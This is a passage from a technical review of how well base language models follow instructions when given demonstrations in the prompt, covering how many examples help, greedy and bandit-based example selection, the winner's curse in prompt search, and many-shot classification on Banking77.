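The scoring may also be biased. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, also wrote the SkillMix examples that the paper prints, so they show the base model how to write like its judge. This might raise an answer's score without making the answer more correct or useful. Scores from human raters or another developer's model would help to show whether this happened, but neither version of the paper reports any for these prompts.

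### Variety of topics, and questions without answers

Random draws can include several similar questions, so the first version of the paper also tested more varied sets. These demonstrations came from OpenHermes-2.5, a larger and more varied collection whose examples are labeled by source. Zhao and colleagues used the labels to spread each set of 3 to 50 demonstrations across different kinds of source. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, these sets scored below URIAL at every size.

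This is weak evidence against variety. The OpenHermes prompts left out URIAL's demonstrations, which the Evol-Instruct prompts kept. The lower scores could come from losing those three good demonstrations, or from the style of the OpenHermes answers. A fairer test would draw varied and unvaried sets from the same collection and treat URIAL's demonstrations the same way in both.

The researchers next took the same OpenHermes questions, deleted the answers, and put URIAL's three complete demonstrations after them. The first-turn score rose from URIAL's 7.0 to about 7.5. At every size, these prompts scored higher than those with the full OpenHermes question-answer pairs, and slightly higher than those with random Evol-Instruct demonstrations.

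So dozens of complete answers helped the model less than three answers in a good style plus a list of other people's questions. The questions might have helped by showing the range of requests to expect, while URIAL's three answers showed how to reply. The experiment also suggests that some answers in ordinary instruction datasets hurt performance when used as demonstrations, because the model copies their style.

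In the last variation, Zhao and colleagues ranked 100 Evol-Instruct examples by how much each had raised the MT-Bench score as a fourth demonstration in the first step of the greedy search. They then added the examples to the prompt in that order, starting with the highest-ranked. The score did not consistently improve beyond six demonstrations in total, so the plateau does not come only from poor examples in the random draws.

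### Eight, twelve and twenty-four examples in other studies

Lin and colleagues had already seen little benefit from going beyond three demonstrations. They wrote five more for a longer version of URIAL, on mathematics, coding, poetry, a step-by-step procedure and safety, which doubled the prompt to about 2,000 tokens. Mistral-7B's average rating on just-eval-instruct went from 4.63 to 4.62, and Llama-2-7B's also barely changed.

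These averages include safety, which improved for both models. The average of the other five ratings fell from 4.34 to 4.25 for Llama and from 4.58 to 4.54 for Mistral. Depth fell the most, by 0.20 for Llama and 0.13 for Mistral. Answers also became about a tenth shorter for Llama and an eighth shorter for Mistral, which left less room for detail. Eight demonstrations are therefore slightly worse than three if helpfulness matters most, but better if the main concern is harmful requests.

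Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval results seem to conflict with Lin and colleagues', as both models Zhao and colleagues tested improved when the number of demonstrations rose from three to ten. But all of those demonstrations came from one dataset, and their answers had roughly the same style. Lin and colleagues added exercises in mathematics and poetry, which call for a different kind of answer from URIAL's long lists. They also used a different benchmark, which didn't correct for length.

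Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tried longer versions of URIAL on newer models and in other languages. They had GPT-4 write more demonstrations, keeping URIAL's ratio of two ordinary questions to one about safety, and tested prompts with 3, 6, 12 and 24 demonstrations. They evaluated the models on just-eval-instruct, using a later GPT-4 model as the judge.

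In English, 12 demonstrations worked best for both of the larger base models. Llama-3.1-8B had trailed its tuned version by 0.76 points on the average of the five ratings other than safety. With 12 demonstrations it trailed by 0.48, which raised the share of the gap closed from about 34% to 59%. EuroLLM-9B, from a family of models built for European languages, scored 0.06 points higher than its tuned version.

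These are large gains for nine more examples, but they did not continue. The table shows how far the prompted base model was behind its tuned version in three cases where the study gives figures for 3, 6 and 12 demonstrations and an outcome for 24, along with the smaller EuroLLM:

| Base model and language | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
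| EuroLLM-9B, Spanish | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Answers broke down |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.84 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B, English | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Answers broke down |

In French, both larger models did best with six demonstrations. The smaller EuroLLM broke down with 24, probably because its context window holds only 4,096 tokens. In Spanish, Llama did worse with 24 demonstrations than with URIAL's original three, but a short context window can't explain this, since Llama's is many times longer than the prompt.

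Two groups using different demonstrations and benchmarks found that the gains on Llama-3.1-8B end early, but their results differ as more demonstrations are added. Zhao and colleagues' scores stay flat over a long range, whereas Ponce and Etchegoyhen found a clear loss with 24 demonstrations. This might be partly because Ponce and Etchegoyhen's demonstrations were versions of one hand-written style, translated where necessary, and a third of them dealt with harmful requests, which don't help with a question about cooking or history.

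Those same demonstrations did help with safety. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rating in Spanish rose from 3.69 with three demonstrations to 4.85 with 12, close to the tuned model's 4.93. The one-billion-parameter Llama's rating kept rising up to 24 demonstrations, from 3.51 to 4.26, even as its other answers got worse. Together with Lin and colleagues' results, this suggests that refusals of harmful requests keep improving with more demonstrations after answers to ordinary requests have leveled off. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval would not show this difference because neither tests safety.

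### Larger and newer base models

Zhao and colleagues' two models date from 2024 and have 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger base model might learn more from the fiftieth demonstration than these did. Ponce and Etchegoyhen's results weakly support this. In English, their models of 1 to 2 billion parameters did best with six demonstrations, and those of 8 to 9 billion did best with twelve. However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and the best number of demonstrations also changed with the language.

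No published study appears to have run the same test on a much larger base model, or on one released in 2025 or 2026. Madan and Subramanian's 2025 workshop paper, *In-Context Alignment at Scale*, tested something different, namely whether models correctly applied growing numbers of rules and invented news items in the prompt. Larger models generally did better, but their accuracy fell as the number of facts grew. We can't infer from these results where the plateau would lie for a larger base model, because a model has to remember rules exactly, whereas demonstrations only have to convey how to answer.

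Madan and Subramanian found that, when the rules resembled one another, models followed those at the beginning and end of the prompt more reliably. If position affects demonstrations similarly, URIAL's three had an advantage in Zhao and colleagues' mixed prompts because they always came last. Shuffling the demonstrations would test this.

The repetition penalty could also have affected the longest prompts. Common programs for running language models apply it to every token in the context, including those in the prompt. If Zhao and colleagues' program did so, then with 250 demonstrations the penalty would have applied to nearly every common word before the model began its answer, pushing the model towards rarer words. This might have contributed to Llama's dip beyond 100 demonstrations. A run without the penalty would show whether it did.

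Every demonstration was a single question with a single answer, and the curves show first-turn scores. They don't show whether 50 demonstrations of longer conversations would help a base model answer follow-up questions, where it trails its tuned version by much more.

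## Classification, where thousands of examples still help

Instruction-following scores level off early, but a model that sorts short texts into many categories can keep improving with hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations.

Banking77, a standard classification dataset, contains messages from bank customers, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. For example, "How long will my payment be pending?" has the label "pending card payment". Each labeled message takes up only about 25 tokens, so thousands fit into a context window that holds about 250 SkillMix examples.

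### From 77 demonstrations to 5,390

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tuned version of the base model that Zhao and colleagues gave 250 demonstrations. The task had 77 classes. Accuracy rose steadily as they added demonstrations and levelled off at about 50 to 70 per class. At 70 per class, or 5,390 in total, the prompt filled the model's context window. Accuracy varied by two to three points across ten random orderings for each number of demonstrations.

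The position of this plateau is uncertain because the sizes Upasani and colleagues list jump from five examples per class to 50, and the context window could fit at most 70. In a run with randomly chosen examples, going from 50 to 70 per class raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.3%, a smaller change than reordering the examples could make. A longer prompt might have helped a little more, or not at all. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they focus on a single benchmark.

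Larger models don't necessarily make better use of very long prompts. The tuned Llama-3.3-70B led the 8-billion-parameter model at small and medium prompt sizes, but the smaller model caught up, and the larger one lost accuracy at the largest size. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports something similar for tasks where a model mainly has to find relevant examples. All the models improved as prompts grew to about 16,000 tokens, but Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-70B had some of the largest drops on longer prompts.

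Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested five classification datasets in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) and found that going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by as much as 50.8 points. They also cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which reported improvements from very long prompts with Google's Gemini 1.5 on both classification and text generation.

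Bertsch and colleagues recorded how many demonstrations a model needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. These are the results for a version of Llama-2-7B with a window of 80,000 tokens:

| Dataset | Labels | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 75 |
| TREC-fine (narrower types of question) | 50 | 500 |
| NLU (requests to a home assistant) | 68 | 500 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 750 |
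| Clinic-150 (requests in ten domains) | 151 | 1,000 |

Datasets with more labels need more demonstrations, but they may also differ in other ways. To test whether the number of labels was responsible, the researchers removed a random half of the labels from each dataset. The number of demonstrations needed then fell by about a third for Banking77 and by more than half for Clinic-150, but it rose for TREC-fine. The number of labels therefore explains only part of the pattern. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, similarly found that 16 to 32 examples were generally enough for two classes, but that sorting into several classes took more.

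### The base model's score of 36%

Upasani and colleagues repeated the Banking77 test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with randomly chosen examples:

| Demonstrations per class | Total | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,850 | 33.9% | 80.8% |
| 70 | 5,390 | 35.9% | 82.3% |

They report that with one to five examples per class, the base model was near chance (about 1.3% correct), but they don't give the scores. They conclude that tuning helps a model interpret instructions and demonstrations, and that a base model can still gain from a very large prompt. The gain from 50 to 70 examples per class was only two points, about what a different ordering could produce, so it is weak evidence that the base model was still improving.

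The results of Bertsch and colleagues make it hard to believe that base models are this bad at the task. The original Llama-2-7B, an older base model, scored 56.4% on Banking77 with at most 100 randomly chosen examples. Two versions with longer context windows reached 82.4% and 88.1%, and the base model Qwen2.5-7B reached 88.6%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the only instruction-tuned model in the main comparison, scored 86.8%. In early tests, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 also performed about equally well.

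The two groups may have got such different results partly because they collected answers differently. Bertsch and colleagues used constrained decoding, which adds a large constant to the raw score of every token that could continue a valid label, so the model can only output one of the 77 labels. Upasani and colleagues mention no such restriction. Without constrained decoding, a base model might write "payment still pending" when the correct label is "pending card payment", and get no credit.

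This probably isn't the whole explanation. When Bertsch and colleagues lifted the restriction on their Llama 2 models, accuracy was lower but still rose with more demonstrations. The wording of the prompt could also matter, as could the base model's ability to handle a prompt that fills its entire window. The gap of about 46 points comes from one base model in one set-up, so it isn't a measure of what base models in general can learn from examples.

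### Similar examples or random ones

Upasani and colleagues also compared selecting demonstrations at random with selecting the messages most similar to the new one. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning. Similar examples were better in small prompts, and the best overall result came from the 77 closest messages, regardless of class. As the prompt grew, selecting by similarity did worse and random selection overtook it.

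The paper also tested taking the closest messages from each class separately. With one per class, the tuned model scored 83.4%, slightly more than it did with 5,390 random examples. With 70 per class, its score dropped to 67.4%. The paper's explanation is that similar examples become redundant as the prompt grows, while random ones stay varied.

Redundancy is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Banking77 has 10,003 training examples, so if the researchers drew on all of them, a random prompt of 5,390 examples would, on average, share more than half of them with a prompt of the same size chosen by similarity.

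The order of the examples might matter more. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label cut accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. If Upasani and colleagues grouped the closest messages by class, this could explain much of the fall to 67.4%.

On Banking77, Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing examples by the words they shared with the new message beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which went up to 128 demonstrations, found that the most similar Banking77 examples consistently beat the least similar ones. There is good evidence, then, that similarity matters a great deal in short prompts and much less in long ones. The finding that it does harm in long prompts comes from one preliminary study.

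Another experiment by Bertsch and colleagues suggests why a few well-chosen examples can replace thousands. They changed the model so that each demonstration could draw only on a limited number of nearby ones (and those at the start of the prompt), while the new message could still draw on all of them. On Banking77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal accuracy. The model seems to classify a message mostly by finding similar demonstrations and using their labels, and less by combining all the examples into a general rule. Choosing similar examples in advance does part of that search.

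### Translation, science questions and worked solutions

Upasani and colleagues also gave the tuned Llama-3.3-70B up to 32 demonstrations of other tasks. Each row below uses its own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | 0 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction (FDA) | 39.65 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.82 | 93.72 | 93.48 | 93.45 |
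| English-to-German translation | 34.51 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Translation, the only kind of open-ended writing the researchers tested, improved little. Four demonstrations added 2.5 points, and 28 more added only 0.5. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed.

The science questions have a fixed set of possible answers, yet performance on them stopped improving just as early. Four questions are too few to teach a model science, so the demonstrations most likely showed it how to present its answer, which is why more of them didn't help. The number of useful demonstrations therefore doesn't depend only on whether a task is open-ended. In the tests by Bertsch and colleagues, summaries of text-message conversations improved up to at least 250 demonstrations, although the Llama 2 models with long context windows ended less than two points above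 the original.

Chung and colleagues found that adding demonstrations with worked solutions often made ordinary tuned models, including Llama-3.3-70B, worse at mathematics, but helped models trained to reason at length before answering. One of these, Qwen3-14B, improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems as the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 128.

The researchers then replaced every worked solution with a copy of the first one, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B's accuracy. With 128, accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the real solutions, so the model must have been getting something from the individual solutions beyond the format and final answers. Since all of these models were tuned, we can't tell from this experiment whether base models can do the same.

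### Does tuning weaken learning from examples?

On Banking77, Upasani and colleagues found the tuned model far ahead of its base version. Other studies suggest that tuning can make a model worse at learning from examples. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, mixed the weights of base and tuned models in different proportions:

mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

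Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. The experiment covered 18 pairs of models and 21 tasks, with a few demonstrations for each task. All 18 pairs did best with λ below 1, usually around 0.5 or 0.6. The best mixture was generally only a few points better than either the base or the tuned model, and it was worse than the tuned model at answering open-ended questions on AlpacaEval 2.0.

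The unmixed base models also did well, beating their tuned versions in 9 of the 18 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the Banking77 test, the base version averaged 59.3, only 1.9 points below the tuned version's 61.2. On many of these tasks, İrsoy and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, so a base model couldn't lose points by phrasing its answer badly. This again suggests that the set-up of the Banking77 test widened the gap.

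In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between examples that bring out something a model can already do and examples that tell it something new, such as how one particular person answers survey questions. They compared the base and tuned versions of three models on both kinds of task. When the examples gave new information, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. They suspect that tuning gives a model strong expectations that examples can't easily override. Their prompts were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the results don't show whether thousands of examples would overcome those expectations.

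*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested a more extreme case by fine-tuning models on answers that all favoured one side. In multiple-choice tests, a measure of how well the prompt could steer the models fell from 88% to 0.9%. The measure fell much less when the models answered in their own words, and ordinary instruction tuning is not deliberately one-sided.

These studies contradict the Banking77 result less directly than they seem to. Tuning can make a model better at understanding the task in a prompt and giving the answer in the right form, but less likely to change its answers in response to new information. The Banking77 score depends on both effects, which Upasani and colleagues did not measure separately.

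### What one more example adds

A Banking77 demonstration can tell the model about a class that no earlier demonstration covered. If all 77 classes were equally common, the expected number still missing after n random demonstrations would be

77 × (76/77)ⁿ

After 10 demonstrations, about 68 classes would be missing, and after 77, about 28 would be. Seeing every class at least once would take roughly 380 demonstrations on average. Even a model that has the full list of labels needs examples to learn where one class ends and the next begins. A customer's message that a new card doesn't work might belong under "card not working" or "activate my card", and another example near that boundary can show which label applies.

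By contrast, ten assistant-style answers all show the model the same format. An eleventh, about boiling an egg, would mostly repeat that format, and its facts wouldn't help the model answer a question about removing rust from a pan.

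## Searching for the best fourth, fifth and sixth example

Scores stop rising after about ten random examples, but a random draw is unlikely to contain the best examples in a dataset. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched for the individual examples that most raised a base model's MT-Bench score, and added up to three of them to URIAL's three. For two base models, the best prompts closed between half and two thirds of the gap between URIAL's first-turn score and the tuned model's. However, they chose the examples using the same 80 questions they report scores on, so some of the gain is probably luck.

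### The search step by step

A greedy search adds the most helpful example at each step and never revisits its earlier choices. (It has nothing to do with greedy decoding.) In the final version of the paper, which Zhao and colleagues posted in April 2025, the search works like this:

1. The researchers draw 100 random candidates from SkillMix's 4,000 examples.
2. They make 100 prompts, each consisting of URIAL and one candidate. The candidate goes before URIAL's three demonstrations, so it is the "fourth" example by count and not by position.
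3. The base model answers the MT-Bench questions with each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answers. The candidate with the highest first-turn score becomes the fourth example.
4. The researchers drop every candidate that scored below 6.2, and add each of the others to the best prompt so far. They run the rating several times and keep the best fifth example.
5. They repeat this for the sixth example.
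6. GPT-4, the benchmark's original judge, rates the winning prompts on the same 80 questions. These are the scores in the paper.

The threshold of 6.2 is lower than URIAL's own score of about 7, probably because GPT-4 Turbo marks more strictly than GPT-4.

The first round alone takes 100 × 80 = 8,000 first-turn answers from the base model and as many ratings from GPT-4 Turbo. Including the follow-up questions doubles both numbers. Testing all 161,700 ways to choose three examples from 100 would take about 13 million first-turn answers. Greedy search avoids this but can miss examples that only work well together.

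### Scores on MT-Bench

Most of the 100 candidates improved the first-turn score when added as a fourth example, though often only slightly. The table shows the scores with the best candidates. It also includes results from an earlier search on Mistral-7B-v0.2, reported in the first version of the paper. That search drew its candidates from the filtered Evol-Instruct examples.

| Base model and source of candidates | URIAL | With a 4th example | With a 5th | With a 6th | Share of the gap closed |
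|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SkillMix | 6.95 | 7.61 | 7.77 | 7.81 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, SkillMix | 7.00 | 7.52 | no gain | no gain | 65% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, Evol-Instruct | 6.99 | 7.46 | 7.69 | 7.68 | 76% |

The last column uses the best score in each row and the revised unprompted scores. For Mistral with SkillMix, for example, the share is (7.52 − 6.52) ÷ (8.06 − 6.52), or 65%. With URIAL alone, the share was about 31% for Mistral and 35% for Llama.

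Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first one or two added examples. Llama gained 0.66 points from the fourth example, 0.16 from the fifth and 0.04 from the sixth, and the last gain is well within the noise.

These shares apply only to first turns. The search did not use second-turn scores, and every candidate example was a single question and answer. URIAL's second-turn score on Mistral was 5.55, against 7.21 for the tuned model. If the new example left URIAL's second-turn score unchanged, the average over both turns would be about 6.5, still more than a point below the tuned model's 7.64.

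### Choosing and reporting on the same 80 questions

The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 100 prompts would each score exactly 7.0 on an endless supply of questions. With only 80 questions, each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors average zero for any one prompt, but picking the highest score favors prompts with large positive errors. The highest of 100 normally distributed errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 7.25 on these questions and about 7.0 on new ones.

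Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead over the average candidate is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for how much:

genuine share of the lead = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and e is the standard deviation of the errors that differ between candidates. If both are 0.1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates leads the average candidate by about 0.35 points, and half of that lead would disappear on new questions.

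Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the winning prompts after GPT-4 Turbo had picked them. Using a second judge removes much of the luck that comes from one judge's inconsistent ratings. But GPT-4 rated answers to the same 80 questions, so an example that happened to suit those questions would still have an advantage.

That kind of luck could have a large effect. If a new example moved each answer's rating up or down by about two points at random, the average over 80 questions would have an error of 2 ÷ √80, or about 0.22. The best of 100 equally good candidates would then appear to gain more than 0.5 points, which is as much as Mistral gained from its fourth SkillMix example. The two-point figure is only an illustration, and we would need the ratings of individual questions to estimate the real error. Candidates are also tested on the same questions, so they share some of their errors, which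 would make the bias smaller.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a somewhat similar search. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, writing four new versions per round for up to 20 rounds. They kept the best version if it beat the current one, and checked the results on 600 separate questions. When the search used 64 questions, the apparent improvement in the later rounds exceeded the real one by 7.2 percentage points. The excess was 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256. MT-Bench has 80 questions, which is much closer to 64 than to 256, though these figures don't carry over to its ten-point scale.

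Such a search can overfit even though the model's weights never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers who tune prompts need separate test questions because their own choice of prompt biases the score.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tried this safeguard with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the best prompt from a shortlist using half the questions and scored it on the other half, scores were 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower, on average, than when they used all the questions for both steps. Some of this drop may come from choosing a worse prompt, since the best one is harder to identify from half the questions.

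Zhao and colleagues' gains are therefore likely overstated but probably real, since most candidate examples improved the score. If luck accounted for 0.2 points of Mistral's 7.52, the share of the gap closed would drop from 65% to 52%.

### The found prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0

Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 to check for overfitting, which is a better test because its 805 questions were not used in the search. Mistral's win rate was 8.09% with URIAL, and 7.91%, 8.38% and 9.22% after they added one, two and three Evol-Instruct examples found by the search. They conclude that the prompt had not completely overfitted to MT-Bench.

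The rise to 9.22% is weak evidence. It is a gain of 1.1 points with no reported spread, and some other Mistral prompts had a spread of 1.3 points over three runs. Random examples from the same dataset did almost as well:

| Prompt for Mistral-7B-v0.2 | MT-Bench, first turn | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL and 17 random Evol-Instruct examples | 7.22 | 8.43% |
| URIAL and 37 random Evol-Instruct examples | 7.33 | 7.18% |
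| URIAL and 2 found Evol-Instruct examples | 7.69 | 8.38% |
| URIAL and 3 found Evol-Instruct examples | 7.68 | 9.22% |

On MT-Bench, the found examples score 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the random ones. On AlpacaEval, two found examples tie with 17 random ones, and three are less than a point ahead. We would expect this pattern if much of the MT-Bench advantage came from fitting its 80 questions. However, the found prompts achieve the same result with much less text.

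Three random SkillMix examples did better than any of these prompts, with a win rate of 12.50%. Both experiments used the same base model and benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues list the same decoding settings for both. But only the Evol-Instruct prompts include URIAL's three demonstrations, as with the random examples from the two datasets. It is also unclear whether the SkillMix prompt kept URIAL's rules.

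On AlpacaEval, switching to a better dataset and dropping URIAL's demonstrations helped more than searching through a worse dataset. Searching within SkillMix might still help. Testing that would require comparing SkillMix examples found by search with randomly chosen ones on AlpacaEval, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Transfer to two other base models

Zhao and colleagues also gave the Evol-Instruct examples they had found with Mistral-7B-v0.2 to two other base models, Mixtral-8x22B and Llama-2-7B-80k, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores, with AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in brackets:

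| Prompt | Llama-2-7B-80k | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 5.19 (1.81%) | 8.28 (14.77%) |
| URIAL and 1 found example | 5.56 (1.50%) | 8.36 (15.74%) |
| URIAL and 2 found examples | 5.57 (1.84%) | 7.79 (13.20%) |
| URIAL and 3 found examples | 5.10 (2.91%) | 8.58 (14.68%) |

The prompt with two found examples was the best for Mistral-7B, but it lowered Mixtral's score by 0.49 points. Adding a third example made it the best prompt for Mixtral and the worst for Llama. Over the six cases, the found examples raised the MT-Bench score by an average of only 0.09 points, compared with 0.62 on Mistral-7B. The average change on AlpacaEval was close to zero. (Zhao and colleagues write that the Llama model gained up to 0.47 points on MT-Bench, but the largest gain in their table is 0.38.)

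These mixed results fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the best examples depend on a base model's pretraining, but the winner's curse could also explain them. If an example scored highest partly because of how Mistral-7B happened to answer certain questions, that part of its advantage would disappear with another model. Repeating the search on Llama or Mixtral and testing the chosen examples on new questions would help to separate the two explanations.

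### Would a larger search find better examples?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge their limited resources and expect a larger search to find more effective prompts. This is plausible, since their 100 candidates were only 2.5% of SkillMix. Testing each of the 4,000 examples in SkillMix as the fourth example would require 320,000 first-turn answers.

In a larger search, luck would also inflate the best score more. The highest of 4,000 random errors is, on average, about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the highest of 100. Hu and Tang got misleading gains when they restarted GEPA, an automatic method for improving instructions, from its own best earlier result. With 16 questions for selection, accuracy appeared to improve by 25 percentage points on each of two classification tasks, but on separate questions it improved by 1.6 and 4.1 points.

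Testing each candidate on more questions would reduce the errors but take more compute. A more efficient search would use fewer questions on candidates that are clearly poor.

### CASE, a cheaper way to search

*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit et al., 2025) treats the choice of examples as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces many slot machines, called "arms", with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best ones in as few plays as possible. Here, each arm is a set of five examples, and pulling it means putting the set in a prompt and measuring the model's accuracy on a small group of validation questions.

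There are far too many possible sets to try each one. The method, called CASE, therefore predicts how good a set is from the examples in it:

predicted score of a set = sum of aᵢ × sᵢ over the examples i in the set

The number sᵢ is example i's average similarity to the validation questions, and aᵢ is a weight that CASE learns from the results so far. Sets can share examples, so testing one set also improves the predictions for others.

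The search then goes as follows:

1. CASE sorts the available examples into five clusters by similarity and forms sets by taking one example from each.
2. It keeps a list of the ten sets with the highest predicted scores and a shorter list of five challengers.
3. In each round, it draws some new sets at random and keeps the most promising as challengers. A challenger replaces the weakest of the top ten if its predicted score is higher.
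4. It tests one set, chosen to reduce the uncertainty about which of two closely matched sets is better, and updates the weights.
5. It stops when no challenger is likely to beat any of the top ten by more than a small margin.

Purohit and colleagues used 20 validation questions per test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CASE needed 480 model calls, enough for 24 tests, while an earlier method called EXPLORA needed 3,619. On another set of mathematics questions, CASE used slightly more calls than EXPLORA. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 79.9% of the GSM8K problems correctly with CASE's examples, 77.9% with EXPLORA's and 67.8% with random ones.

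The researchers also tested each set of examples once and kept the one that scored highest, which resembles the first round of Zhao and colleagues' search. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 76.7%, and on questions about financial reports it fell from 59.7% to 54.1%. The researchers attribute this to overfitting the validation questions.

In these tests, examples transferred between models better than Zhao and colleagues' did. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo scores above, CASE selected the examples using the much smaller Mistral-7B. Perhaps a well-explained mathematics solution helps most models in the same way, while the effect of an assistant-style answer depends more on the base model's existing tendencies.

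The main tests of CASE used questions about mathematics, tables, financial reports and common sense, whose answers a program can check. No published study appears to have tried CASE on assistant behaviour. That would require a judge model to rate every answer, which adds cost and noise.

The prediction formula may also suit assistant behaviour less well. It adds up each example's contribution, so it can't account for overlap between two examples that are each useful alone but teach the model the same thing. Drawing examples from different clusters makes such overlap less likely when the examples differ in topic. But two answers on unrelated topics can still demonstrate the same assistant style, and the small gains from Llama's fifth and sixth examples suggest that such overlap is common.

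## Choosing examples by similarity and rewriting them for style

Zhao and colleagues' greedy search picks examples by their effect on the score, regardless of their content, and produces a single prompt that is used for every question. Han's 2023 method selects examples that resemble the question, so the prompt changes with each one. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) looked for the styles that helpful examples share and had a language model rewrite other examples in those styles. Together, the results suggest that an example's style matters more than its subject.

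### Fetching about nine similar examples

Han started with 9,716 opening questions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and paired each with an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Taking all the answers from one model gave them a more consistent style. For each new question, the method works like this:

1. A retrieval model called Contriever turns the question into an embedding and finds the stored questions with the closest embeddings. It doesn't look at the answers.
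2. The program adds the closest questions and their answers to the prompt until the next pair would take the total over 3,000 tokens. It skips any pair longer than 500 tokens. On average, 9.4 pairs fit.
3. It puts the closest pair last, right before the new question.
4. The base model continues from the words "Here's an example answer", which also introduce every answer in the demonstrations.

Han tested this on 300 questions from LIMA, with five answers to each, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of two OpenAI models:

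| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins or draws against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no demonstrations | 11.4% | not tested |
| Llama-2-13B, random demonstrations | 62.9% | not tested |
| Guanaco-13B, fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples | 76.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, similar demonstrations | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, official tuned version | 84.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, similar demonstrations | 88.5% | 53.7% |

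On the first measure, random demonstrations closed 71% of the gap between Llama-2-13B and its tuned version, and ones similar to the question closed 92%. Han concludes that examples should be targeted at the question. The 15.5-point difference is well outside the reported spreads, but random demonstrations alone produced about three quarters of the total gain.

Both shares are probably too high. Han sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhao and colleagues later found that an unprompted base model's score depends heavily on temperature, so 11.4% may be an unusually low starting point. ChatGPT was also a harder opponent. The prompted Llama-2-13B beat it outright only 16.3% of the time, slightly less often than Guanaco did (18.3%), and leads Guanaco in the table only because of draws. Draws may have been common because ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations' answers.

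The demonstrations don't have to match the question closely. One test question asked for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. The five closest stored questions were one about the boiling points of elements and four requests for poems on other subjects, such as an angry banana. In some attempts, the 13-billion-parameter model combined the two kinds of example into a rhyming poem about the elements, and in others it only listed the elements.

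The retrieval test by Lin and colleagues, in which Llama-2-7B scored 3.72 against 4.33 with URIAL, used an improved version of this method, with 800,000 pairs to draw on and a different embedding model. More than half of the difference between the two scores comes from the safety rating:

| Llama-2-7B | Average of the five ordinary ratings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 3.16 | 1.57 |
| Similar demonstrations | 4.03 | 2.17 |
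| URIAL | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| Official tuned version | 4.36 | 5.00 |

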